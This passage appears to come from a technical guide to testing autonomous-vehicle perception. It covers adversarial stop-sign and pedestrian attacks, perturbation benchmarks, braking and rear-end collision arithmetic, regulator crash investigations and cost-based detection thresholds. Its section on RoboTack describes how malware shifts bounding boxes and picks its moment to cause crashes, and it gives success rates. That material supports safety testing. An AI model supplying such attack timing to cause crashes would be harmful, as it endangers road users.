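| YOLOv5, FTE | 26% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

Under attack, the detectors missed the stop sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the car always stopped in time. The highest figure, for YOLOv2, overstates the attack's effect. YOLOv2 never detected the normal sign from beyond 20 metres, so it would have missed any stop sign in most of those frames.

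Where the misses occurred mattered more than their number. At 30 mph, the car had to start braking about 15 metres from the stop line. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 detected the normal sign in every frame and the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the car was already tracking the sign when it reached the braking point.

Even with no violations in ten independent runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level. A later comparison in the paper includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for the normal sign, and it leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The finding of no violations for those two detectors therefore probably rests on the lower speeds.

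The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with other settings. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, there were still no violations. At 3.4 metres per second squared, which requires the car to start braking much earlier, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's.

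An existing attack on pedestrian detection caused collisions in simulation. When a pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, the car hit them in 47% of runs on average, and in 60% with YOLOv5 at 35 mph. The published comparison has no runs with an ordinary shirt, so it does not show how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the stop-sign attacks to account for the whole driving system, focusing on the distances that matter for braking, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

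### Missing four frames in a row

A short calculation shows why a detection rate of 90.4% was enough. At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres a second and crosses the band from 15 to 20 metres in 0.37 seconds. At an assumed 10 frames a second, that is about four frames. The detector misses the sign in 9.6% of frames, so if frames are independent, the chance of missing all four is:

$$0.096^4 \approx 0.000085 \approx \frac{1}{12{,}000}$$

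This is the chance of having no detection at all, but a tracker may need several detections. Under Apollo's rule, the sign is confirmed within the band only if it is detected in all four frames, which has a chance of 0.904<sup>4</sup>, or 67%. At 20 frames a second, the band holds about seven frames, and the chance of four detections in a row rises to 86%. Detections from further away also help, since YOLOv3 found the attacked sign in 38% of frames between 20 and 25 metres.

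The assumption that misses in different frames are independent is harder to defend, because neighbouring frames look alike and misses tend to occur several frames in a row. The simulation relied on the same assumption, since it discarded each detection at random.

Jha and colleagues measured such runs for natural errors by counting how many frames in a row YOLOv3 failed to place a good box on an object during ten minutes of simulated driving. The run lengths followed an exponential distribution, as expected if each miss has a constant chance of continuing into the next frame. They report that their attacks stayed within the 99th percentile of natural runs, and their shortest pedestrian attack had a median of 14 frames. If one natural run in a hundred lasts at least 14 frames, the chance that a miss continues is about 70%.

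| Assumption | Chance of missing all four frames |
|---|---|
| Frames are independent | 1 in 12,000 |
| 70% of misses continue into the next frame | 1 in 30 |
| All four frames have the same result | 1 in 10 |

The 70% comes from another test, which counted badly placed boxes as misses, so the middle row is only an illustration. Still, the answer changes by a factor of about 400 while the detection rate stays at 90.4%. A tester who has filmed a real approach should feed the tracker the recorded sequence of hits and misses rather than reduce it to a detection rate and draw frames at random.

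### RoboTack

RoboTack, the malware that Jha and colleagues designed, targets tracking and fusion directly. It assumes an attacker who knows the driving software and can alter the live camera feed. It works in three stages:

1. It picks the object nearest the car and checks whether a false track would matter. For a car ahead, it could make the track leave the lane or disappear. For a parked car, it could move the track into the lane.
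2. A small neural network predicts how much stopping room would remain if the attack lasted a given number of frames. RoboTack waits until the predicted margin is small enough.
3. It shifts the object's box a little in each frame, staying within the detector's normal error, and then maintains the false track until the attack ends.

The attack caused emergency braking in 75.2% of 851 runs. It caused crashes in 52.6% of the 568 runs in which a crash was possible. When the targets, timing and duration were random, the car braked hard in 2.3% of 131 runs and never crashed.

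Those random attacks took place in a different traffic scenario. A fairer comparison used the same scenarios and the same kinds of false track but started the attack at random times. Emergency braking then occurred in 27.0% of runs and crashes in 5.1%. The table lists results for chosen timing first and random timing second. The cameras recorded 15 frames a second.

| False track | Median length with chosen timing | Emergency braking | Crashes |
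|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears | 48 frames (3.2 s) | 53.5% / 11.6% | 31.7% / 4.4% |
| Car ahead leaves the lane | 65 frames (4.3 s) | 37.3% / 7.3% | 17.3% / 2.8% |
| Crossing pedestrian disappears | 14 frames (0.9 s) | 94.4% / 39.4% | 82.6% / 10.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian leaves the lane | 32 frames (2.1 s) | 97.8% / 6.6% | 84.1% / 3.5% |
| Parked car enters the lane | 48 frames (3.2 s) | 94.6% / 50% | Not applicable |
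| Pedestrian beside the lane enters it | 24 frames (1.6 s) | 78.5% / 48.1% | Not applicable |

Hiding a vehicle took more than three times as many frames as hiding a pedestrian. Jha and colleagues attribute this to LiDAR detecting distant vehicles better than distant pedestrians. Timing mattered most for errors that removed an object from the lane. Errors that moved an object into the lane made the car brake hard in about half the runs, even when the attack started at a random time.

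The stop-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tested targeted all distances, including many where missing the sign had no consequence. RoboTack concentrated on a few seconds when the car had little room left. A tester who perturbs frames at random will therefore probably underestimate what a well-timed attack can do.

Jha and colleagues counted any run with a safety margin below 4 metres as a crash, because the simulator stopped when objects came that close. They also implemented the attack by fault injection, deliberately introducing errors into the running system, so the results are better evidence of how false tracks affect Apollo than of how reliably an altered image would produce them.

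### When segmentation scores and driving results disagree

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) applied the same kinds of image perturbation to a segmentation model and a driving model. The segmentation model, SegFormer, labelled images from a synthetic street dataset. The driving model, DAVE-2, turned camera images directly into steering and throttle commands in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each perturbation had five strengths, and the car drove ten roads at each. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

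| Perturbation | Mean IoU | Success in Udacity | Left the lane / timed out (of 50) | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | None | 100% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 20 / 0 | 94% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 35 / 0 | 96% |
| JPEG artifacts | 0.59 | 66% | 1 / 16 | 98% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 0 / 0 | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 0 / 2 | 100% |

JPEG artifacts barely lowered IoU but cut driving success in Udacity to 66%. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, damaged the masks far more but left success at 96%. However, 16 of the 17 JPEG failures were time-outs, so in most of them the car was too slow rather than off the road. Sharpening is a clearer example of the mismatch between IoU and driving, because it left IoU unchanged but sent the car out of its lane in 20 of 50 runs.

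The driving model never used SegFormer's masks, and the two models saw different images. The table therefore shows that one model's segmentation score is a poor guide to how another model drives, but not whether a bad mask would reach the planner in a system that uses masks. Results from one simulator also may not hold in another. Snow caused 35 failures in Udacity and only two in Donkey Car, possibly because the two simulate the car's movement differently.

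### Tests on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with a Volkswagen Passat on a public street at 20 km/h. They tested a camera model that steers directly from images and a separate LiDAR system with its own perception and planning. They first used recorded data to measure the effect of each perturbation, then selected the ones that ran fast enough and injected them into the live sensor stream.

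The JPEG result partly recurred. JPEG artifacts made the car oversteer at the three highest strengths, while it completed the route under the strongest impulse noise. But the steering model's mean squared error on recorded images was already higher for JPEG artifacts (0.35) than for impulse noise (0.10). In this case, a score from the model that drove the car correctly indicated which perturbation would affect driving more, which SegFormer's IoU had not done in the earlier study.

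The error measured on recorded data did not always predict failure on the road. High-pass filtering produced an average error of 0.10 but led to a collision at its highest strength. Simulated raindrops produced an error of 0.80, yet the car completed the route. Across the camera tests, the rank correlation between recorded error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. None of the five worst cases on recorded data was among the five worst on the road. Each perturbation had one reported outcome at each strength tested, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

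The LiDAR system is closer to the design in which a planner receives separate objects. Its rank correlation between lost detections and failures was weaker, at 0.40. One type of noise preserved 94% of detections on average in recorded data, but the car collided after a tenth of the route. Thinning the laser points preserved only 74%, yet the car finished the route at every strength tested.

Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles disappear and reappear across consecutive frames during the drives. This flicker wasn't visible in the average detection rate within 5 metres, which stayed at 94% or higher in successful runs. They suggest that the flicker kept the planner from settling on a stable path. A tester should therefore log every change in the planner's object list, including how long each gap lasts and whether the object returns with the same identity and velocity.

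### Detecting the object before the braking point

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, propose a test that accounts for both distance and persistence. They averaged the stop-sign confidence of five detectors, mostly in simulated scenes. At 30 mph on a dry road, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, then stay at least that high.

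Their examples include several ways to fail:

- A parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather. Confidence was almost zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only below 13.55.
- On a rainy night with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and then recovered.
- A sign with altered colour, contrast and texture started at about 0.65 in clear weather. Confidence dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 metres and was 0.40 at the stopping distance.

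In the last example, a test that checked only the first detection might have passed the model, even though the model nearly lost the sign just before the car had to react.

The limit of 25.55 metres is stricter than the 15 metres in the study by Wang and colleagues because it allows for about a second of reaction time. YOLOv3 would probably have failed to meet the stricter limit even with a normal sign, because it detected the normal sign in only 12% of frames between 25 and 30 metres.

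Vassilev and colleagues tested without a tracker, and their average over five detectors may not show what a car using one of them would receive. An average of 0.40 could come from five middling scores, or from two scores of 1 and three missed detections. To test a particular car, the tester can use the output of that car's tracker instead of the average and record the distance at which the object enters the planner's list and stays there. Confirming an object uses up part of the time the car has to react. At 10 frames a second, the four detections Apollo requires take up to 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 5.4 metres. Each time the tracker drops the object, the car travels that far again before the object is reconfirmed.

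## Judging what each error makes the car do

An error that reaches the planner may not change what the car does. If the car would drive straight past a pedestrian on the pavement anyway, it hardly matters if the planner's object list omits that pedestrian. To judge an error, a tester has to compare what the car does with the incorrect list to what it would do with the correct one, and work out whether the difference could hurt anyone.

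The calculations below use invented situations on a flat, dry road. The brakes take effect at once and slow the car at 7 m/s², which is hard braking.

### Braking late for a missed object

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and a braking rate of 7 m/s², that is 13.8 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 17 metres ahead, the car has 3.2 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.23 seconds at 50 km/h.

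Suppose a perturbation keeps the pedestrian off the planner's list for 0.5 seconds. The car travels 6.9 metres in that time, which leaves a distance d of 10.1 metres for braking, and it hits the pedestrian at:

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad} = \sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 10.1} \approx 7.2 \text{ m/s} \approx 26 \text{ km/h}$$

| Time the pedestrian is missing | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Car stops 3.2 m short |
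| 0.2 s | Car stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.3 s | Impact at 13 km/h |
| 0.5 s | Impact at 26 km/h |
| 1.0 s | Impact at 44 km/h |
| 1.3 s or more | Impact at 50 km/h |

The impact speed rises most steeply just after the spare time runs out. A tester should therefore measure the delay from the last moment at which the car could still have stopped. If the car starts braking Δ seconds after that moment, the formula becomes:

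$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2av\Delta}$$

A car that brakes half a second too late hits the obstacle at 27 km/h if it was travelling at 30 km/h, at 35 km/h if it was travelling at 50 km/h, and at 50 km/h if it was travelling at 100 km/h.

Sometimes the perturbation accounts for only part of the impact speed. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It would hit the pedestrian at 27 km/h even if the model never missed them, and a delay of 0.5 seconds raises that to 38 km/h. Running the same calculation on the clean output shows how much the perturbation added to the impact speed.

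Real systems also need more room to stop than the formula gives. At 30 km/h, the formula gives 5 metres, far less than Feifel and colleagues' 22 metres, which presumably allow for detection time, brake delay or gentler braking.

### Braking for a phantom object

When a car brakes hard for a phantom pedestrian, the main danger is usually that the vehicle behind will hit it. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h and can brake equally hard, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The vehicle behind travels 20.8 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, for a total of 34.6 metres.

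- A follower one second behind starts with a gap of 13.9 metres. The car in front moves another 13.8 metres before it stops, so the follower has 27.7 metres and hits it at about 35 km/h.
- A follower two seconds behind has 41.6 metres and stops with about 7 metres to spare.

If both vehicles brake equally hard to a standstill, they collide whenever the gap in seconds is shorter than the following driver's reaction time, whatever their speed. A following lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs a longer gap, 1.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 100 km/h, so a two-second gap is too short at the higher speed.

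Many phantoms disappear before the car has stopped. If the car then holds its reduced speed and the follower copies the braking 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by:

$$\text{gap lost} = \text{speed lost} \times \text{reaction time}$$

A phantom object that triggers half a second of full braking slows the car by 3.5 m/s and shortens the gap to the vehicle behind by 5.3 metres. If that vehicle is following one second behind, it will hit the car only if the car loses more than two-thirds of its speed. That takes 1.3 seconds of full braking from 50 km/h and 2.6 seconds from 100 km/h, because a one-second gap is longer in metres at higher speed.

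The risk of a rear-end collision also depends on how hard the car brakes. If it brakes for the phantom at 3 m/s² and a follower one second behind brakes at 7 m/s², the gap between them never falls below about 8 metres.

### Swerving and blocking the lane

A planner may steer around a phantom instead. Suppose it has to move the car 2 metres sideways, and the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². The car accelerates sideways for half the manoeuvre and slows its sideways movement for the other half, which takes:

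$$T = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{4}} \approx 1.4 \text{ s}$$

| Speed | Distance to swerve 2 m | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 19.6 m | 13.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 39.3 m | 55.1 m |

Above about 71 km/h, a car needs less distance to swerve than to stop, so a planner that chooses the shorter manoeuvre would swerve around phantoms mainly at high speed. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so a 2-metre swerve puts it more than a metre into the next lane. If the same perturbation hides a cyclist there, the phantom and the missed cyclist together cause a collision that neither error would have caused alone.

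Swerving can be dangerous even when the next lane is free. In Philadelphia in March 2024, a driver swerved around two stationary cars on a motorway, then lost control and hit the roadside barriers, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A planner that swerved around a phantom object would create the same risk without preventing a collision.

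If the phantom stays and the planner finds no way around it, the car stops and blocks the lane. Suppose 20 vehicles a minute arrive behind it, and 30 a minute can leave once the lane reopens. A one-minute stop creates a queue of 20 vehicles that takes another two minutes to clear, and the drivers lose a total of 30 minutes. With a two-minute stop, they lose 120 minutes, because both the queue and the time it lasts double. An ambulance in the queue would make the delay more serious.

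### Distance errors from a degraded mask

A single camera can estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road. For a level camera on a flat road, the distance Z depends on the focal length f in pixels, the camera's height h, and the number of pixels y between the horizon and the object's base:

$$Z = \frac{f \times h}{y} = \frac{1000 \times 1.5 \text{ m}}{50} = 30 \text{ m}$$

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.5 metres above the road, and the base of the car ahead is 50 pixels below the horizon, the estimated distance to that car is 30 metres. If the mask loses 5 pixels at the bottom, its base is only 45 pixels below the horizon and the estimate rises to 33.3 metres. If the mask gains 5 pixels at the bottom, the estimate falls to 27.3 metres.

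| True distance | Base below horizon | Estimate with base 5 pixels too high | Estimate with base 5 pixels too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 10.3 m | 9.7 m |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 33.3 m | 27.3 m |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 75 m | 50 m |

The distance error shrinks as the car approaches, which limits the harm. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a parked car, the bottom of the mask stays 5 pixels too high, and braking starts only when the estimated distance falls to 13.8 metres, the distance required to stop. The true distance is then 13.2 metres, so the car hits the parked car at about 10 km/h. With a one-metre safety margin, it would stop in time. A mask that extends too low makes the car brake slightly early.

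A camera that tilts by 0.3 degrees, as it might on a bump, produces the same 5-pixel error even if the mask is perfect. Testers should check whether the system already corrects for tilt or allows for errors of this size before treating a small shift as dangerous.

### Width and free space

At 30 metres, one pixel corresponds to 3 centimetres across the road. Suppose the planner requires 25 centimetres of clearance on each side, so a car 1.8 metres wide needs a gap of 2.3 metres. Two parked cars 30 metres ahead are only 2.1 metres apart, but each car's mask is missing 5 pixels on the side facing the gap. The gap therefore appears to be 2.4 metres wide, and the planner accepts it.

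From 20 metres, the same pixel errors add only 20 centimetres to the gap's apparent width, and at any shorter distance the planner correctly classifies the gap as too narrow. A car doing 50 km/h can still stop, but one doing 70 km/h needs 27 metres, so it would enter the gap with 15 centimetres of clearance on each side. Enlarged masks make a 2.4-metre gap look too narrow until the car is within 10 metres, so the car slows or stops unnecessarily.

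An error at the bottom of the mask also changes the estimated width, because the system multiplies the width in pixels by the estimated distance. A car 60 pixels wide at 30 metres is 1.8 metres wide. If the system places it at 33.3 metres, it calculates a width of 2 metres from the same 60 pixels. Losing pixels at the bottom therefore makes an object seem further away and wider, which can partly offset the width lost when pixels are also missing at the sides.

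For a planner that uses road pixels to work out where there is free space, the position of a wrong label matters as much as its size. With the same camera, five rows of pixels cover 3.3 metres of road just over 30 metres away, but only about 30 centimetres of road just over 10 metres away.

### Speed estimates

A constant mask error has a modest effect on estimated speed. If the base of the mask stays 5 pixels too high while the true distance falls from 30 to 20 metres, the estimated distance falls from 33.3 to 21.4 metres, so the car seems to approach the object 19% faster than it does.

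An error that changes over time can have a much larger effect. Suppose the car ahead stays 30 metres away, and a perturbation lowers the base of its mask by 5 pixels over half a second. The estimated distance falls by 2.7 metres, as if the gap were closing at about 20 km/h, and the planner may brake. In the dangerous case, the gap actually closes from 30 to 26.7 metres in that half second while the mask loses about 6 pixels at the bottom. The estimate stays at 30 metres, which hides a closing speed of about 24 km/h.

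The tracker's filter would smooth out part of such a change, and a radar's direct speed measurement could contradict it. Testers should still record how quickly the bottom edge moves as well as how far it is from its correct position.

### When a wrong label changes the prediction

Confusing one kind of road user with another matters mainly when the system uses the label to predict where the object will go.

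Suppose a cyclist on a side road is 12 metres from the car's lane and riding towards it at 5 m/s. The cyclist will be in the lane between about 2.4 and 3.5 seconds from now. The car, travelling at 50 km/h, is 40 metres from the same point and will reach it in 2.9 seconds, so it has to brake. If the model labels the cyclist as a pedestrian and the predictor uses a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the cyclist is predicted to reach the lane in 8.6 seconds and the planner doesn't brake. If the predictor used the measured speed instead, the car would brake under either label.

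Labels therefore matter most for objects whose movement gives the system little information, such as those that have just appeared or are standing still. A planner that recognises a pedestrian at the kerb might slow to 30 km/h as a precaution, which cuts the stopping distance from 13.8 to 5 metres. If the model labels the pedestrian as a pole, the planner has no reason to slow down, and the car still needs 13.8 metres to stop when the pedestrian steps out.

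### Field evidence on braking for nothing

The investigations described here are evidence of what happens when a car brakes without reason or fails to brake, whatever the cause. None of them attributes a crash or a braking event to an attack, or establishes that a segmentation mask was wrong.

The largest record of unnecessary braking is *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The document, dated 29 June 2026, closed an inquiry into about 695,000 Tesla cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA announced the closure on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

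Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many reports mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates and identified no collisions. It closed the inquiry because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it did not mean no defect exists.

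The gap formula helps explain why there were no collisions. When the car slows by 20 mph, a follower with a 1.5-second reaction time loses 13.4 metres of its gap. At 70 mph, a one-second gap is 31.3 metres, so that follower would still have about 18 metres left. It would hit the car only if it were less than about 0.43 seconds behind.

This is good evidence that brief braking on a fast road rarely causes a crash when a driver can override it. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars or about full emergency braking, which NHTSA treated as a separate system. NHTSA opened another inquiry in January 2025, and its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 106 complaints.

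The Tesla reports are also weak evidence that a second sensor is useful. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. However, complaints also rose around recalls and news coverage, and the document does not establish that removing the radar caused the braking.

### Teslas that stopped on freeways

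Two fatal crashes in October 2025 suggest how dangerous a complete stop can be. In *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, Lambert (2026) matched one of them to a report Tesla filed with the regulator. A Model 3 was stopped in a freeway lane in Mesa, Arizona, at about 3 a.m. when a pickup truck hit it from behind and killed the Tesla's driver. Tesla's report lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph.

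The other crash happened in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m., according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*. There too, another vehicle hit a stationary Model 3 and the Tesla's driver died. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* that state troopers could not say why the car had stopped.

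*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons for both stops, so neither crash is an established case of a phantom object. A car can also stop because of a fault or because its driver does not respond to warnings. Whatever the reason for the stops, the crashes show the danger of standing still in a fast lane. A driver approaching at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 117 metres to stop, so has to realise from at least that far away that the car ahead is not moving.

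### Crashes into stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into openpilot, driver-assistance software that runs on devices owners install in their own cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that cars using it had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane, killing three people and injuring 11. The inquiry covers an estimated 30,000 comma.ai devices.

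The regulator's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". These are two different failures, since a car can detect a vehicle and still not respond adequately. The company warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect performance and that openpilot limits how hard it brakes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). If software limited braking to 3.5 m/s², for example, a car doing 100 km/h would need 110 metres to stop instead of 55, so it could hit a stationary vehicle that it had detected 80 metres away.

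Modified software also makes it harder to judge how an error will affect the car's driving. In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. IT之家 reports that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party version of openpilot.

NTSB investigated two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at 74.7 and 72.4 mph. The recorded data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either crash. Three people in the stationary cars died, and both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

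The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness probably exceeded what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. It also found that one Ford driver was distracted, while the other was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. Had the driver in Philadelphia kept to the 45 mph limit, the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or reduce the impact. By the braking formula, a car needs 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and 75 metres from 72.4 mph.

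Fog is closer to the perturbations that testers use. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). According to Newsday, it was examining nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions in which the cameras had missed hazards and the software had not alerted the driver quickly enough.

Similar problems occur in robotaxis, where a driver's errors don't complicate the analysis. NHTSA reviewed videos of crashes involving Avride's automated cars in Dallas and Austin. Some cars failed to slow or stop for slow or stationary vehicles, and others changed lanes into traffic beside them. The inquiry also covers how the cars respond to objects that partly block the lane, where a mask that is too narrow could matter. NHTSA has not said that perception caused these crashes.

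### Are misses always worse than phantoms?

The investigations seem to support the claim that missed objects are more dangerous than phantom ones. Thousands of reports of unnecessary braking in Teslas included no identified collisions, while all five openpilot reports were crashes. But these are different kinds of report. Drivers complained about unexpected braking even when it didn't cause a crash, whereas a missed car may leave no record if the driver brakes in time.

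AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested driver-assistance systems in heavy traffic and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers had to intervene in 85% of these events. The most common event was an inadequate response to a vehicle cutting in, which happened once every 8.6 miles. Because drivers intervene so often, we can't tell from crash reports alone how often a late or missing response leads to harm.

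The errors must last equally long to be compared directly. In the table below, the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the pedestrian or phantom is 17 metres ahead when the error begins, and the following vehicle is one second behind with a 1.5-second reaction time. After braking for a brief phantom, the car stays at its reduced speed.

| Length of error | Missed pedestrian | Phantom pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
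| 0.2 s | Car stops 0.4 m short | Car slows by 5 km/h, no collision |
| 0.5 s | Car hits pedestrian at 26 km/h | Car slows by 13 km/h, no collision |
| 1 s | Car hits pedestrian at 44 km/h | Car slows by 25 km/h, no collision |
| 2 s | Car hits pedestrian at 50 km/h | Car stops, follower hits it at 35 km/h |
| 1 minute | Car hits pedestrian at 50 km/h | Same rear-end collision, and the car blocks the lane |

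For errors lasting half a second to a second, missing a pedestrian is clearly worse than braking for a phantom. With longer errors, the consequences of the miss stop growing once the car has hit the pedestrian, while a car stopped for a phantom remains in danger from every vehicle that arrives behind it. At 50 km/h the miss is still worse after two seconds, because the pedestrian has no protection and takes on nearly the full speed of the car. When a following car hits the stopped one, each changes speed by only about 18 km/h if they have equal mass and move off together.

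Distance and traffic can reverse the ranking. A pedestrian 60 metres ahead can be missing from the list for 3.3 seconds before a car at 50 km/h has to brake, so a three-second miss does no harm. A three-second phantom 17 metres ahead stops the car and causes the rear-end collision. The same phantom causes no collision if no car is following or if the following car is two seconds behind.

Low speed can also make a failure to avoid an object less serious than a needless stop. A car that stops for a phantom object on a freeway at night is in much more danger than one that fails to detect a post while parking. In April 2026, the regulator closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely in car parks and on private property. The regulator had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries or deaths, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote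 Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

The claim is therefore false as a general rule, though it holds for brief errors close to the car at town speeds. A tester should replay each error at several speeds and durations, with and without a vehicle close behind. For each run, they should record the speed of any impact, who was hit, and how long the car stood still in the lane.

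## Setting thresholds and choosing defences

Lowering the confidence threshold makes a model miss fewer pedestrians but report more phantom objects. The right threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does, and decision theory gives a way to calculate the threshold from these harms.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a possible pedestrian is real, C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of ignoring a real one, and C<sub>FP</sub> the cost of braking for a phantom. Ignoring the pedestrian has an expected cost of p × C<sub>FN</sub>, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>. The car should brake when ignoring costs more:

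$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a phantom are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.2, and at 100 times it falls to 1/101, or about 0.01. The car would then brake for objects that are almost certainly not there, because 99 needless stops do slightly less harm than one miss.

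The rule uses true probabilities, and a model's scores may not be true probabilities. If only 10 of 1,000 predictions with scores around 0.05 are real objects, a score of 0.05 means a probability of 0.01. A tester who wants to act at a probability of 0.01 should set the threshold at 0.05.

A car can also slow gently instead of ignoring an object or braking hard. Suppose that missing a real pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm, braking hard for a phantom does 100, and slowing gently for a phantom does 5. Slowing gently for a real pedestrian leaves some risk, counted as 200 units of harm, and braking hard removes it.

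| Probability that the pedestrian is real | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of slowing gently | Cost of braking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 5.2 | 99.9 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 14.8 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 102.5 | 50 |

With these costs, the car should do nothing below a probability of about 0.6%, slow down between 0.6% and 32%, and brake hard above that. A single threshold in the segmentation model can't produce this behaviour. The planner needs the doubtful objects along with their probabilities, and Autoware's object list has a field for these probabilities.

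### Choosing the costs

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, extended the rule to semantic segmentation, where a pixel can have any of 19 classes. They assign a cost c(k′, k) to labelling a pixel k′ when its true class is k, and choose the label with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_{k'} \sum_{k} c(k', k)\, p(k \mid x)$$

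Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.90 for road, 0.06 for person and 0.04 for building. Labelling a person as anything else carries a penalty of 100, and every other confusion carries a penalty of 1. The label "road" has an expected penalty of 0.06 × 100 + 0.04 = 6.04, while "person" has one of only 0.94, so the pixel gets the label "person". Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number would not change the label, because the choice depends only on the ratios between penalties.

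Chan and colleagues used Cityscapes to compare three sets of penalties for confusing one class with another. The usual rule, which picks the most probable class, penalises all confusions equally. The "altruistic" penalties prioritise road users, and the "egoistic" penalties prioritise the car's passenger. The table covers the part of the image where road is the most common class. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

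| Costs | Recall for persons | Precision for persons | Person pixels missed, per 1,000 | False person pixels, per 1,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% | 50 | 107 |
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 2 | 1,429 |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 299 | 46 |

Moving from equal to altruistic costs recovers 48 person pixels per 1,000 and adds about 1,320 false ones, or 27 for each pixel recovered. These are pixel rates, so the tester still has to count objects to see whether the false pixels form phantom objects or only a border around real pedestrians.

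Choosing a weight for each kind of error is harder than applying it. Chan and colleagues set their weights ad hoc and did not try to settle which are right. They point out that some schools of ethics rule out weighing lives at all, and that the law may restrict the choice. But an engineer who sets no weights is still using the usual rule, which weights all errors equally, and few people would defend that. In *What should AI see?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues turned to public opinion to decide how an AI should perceive the street.

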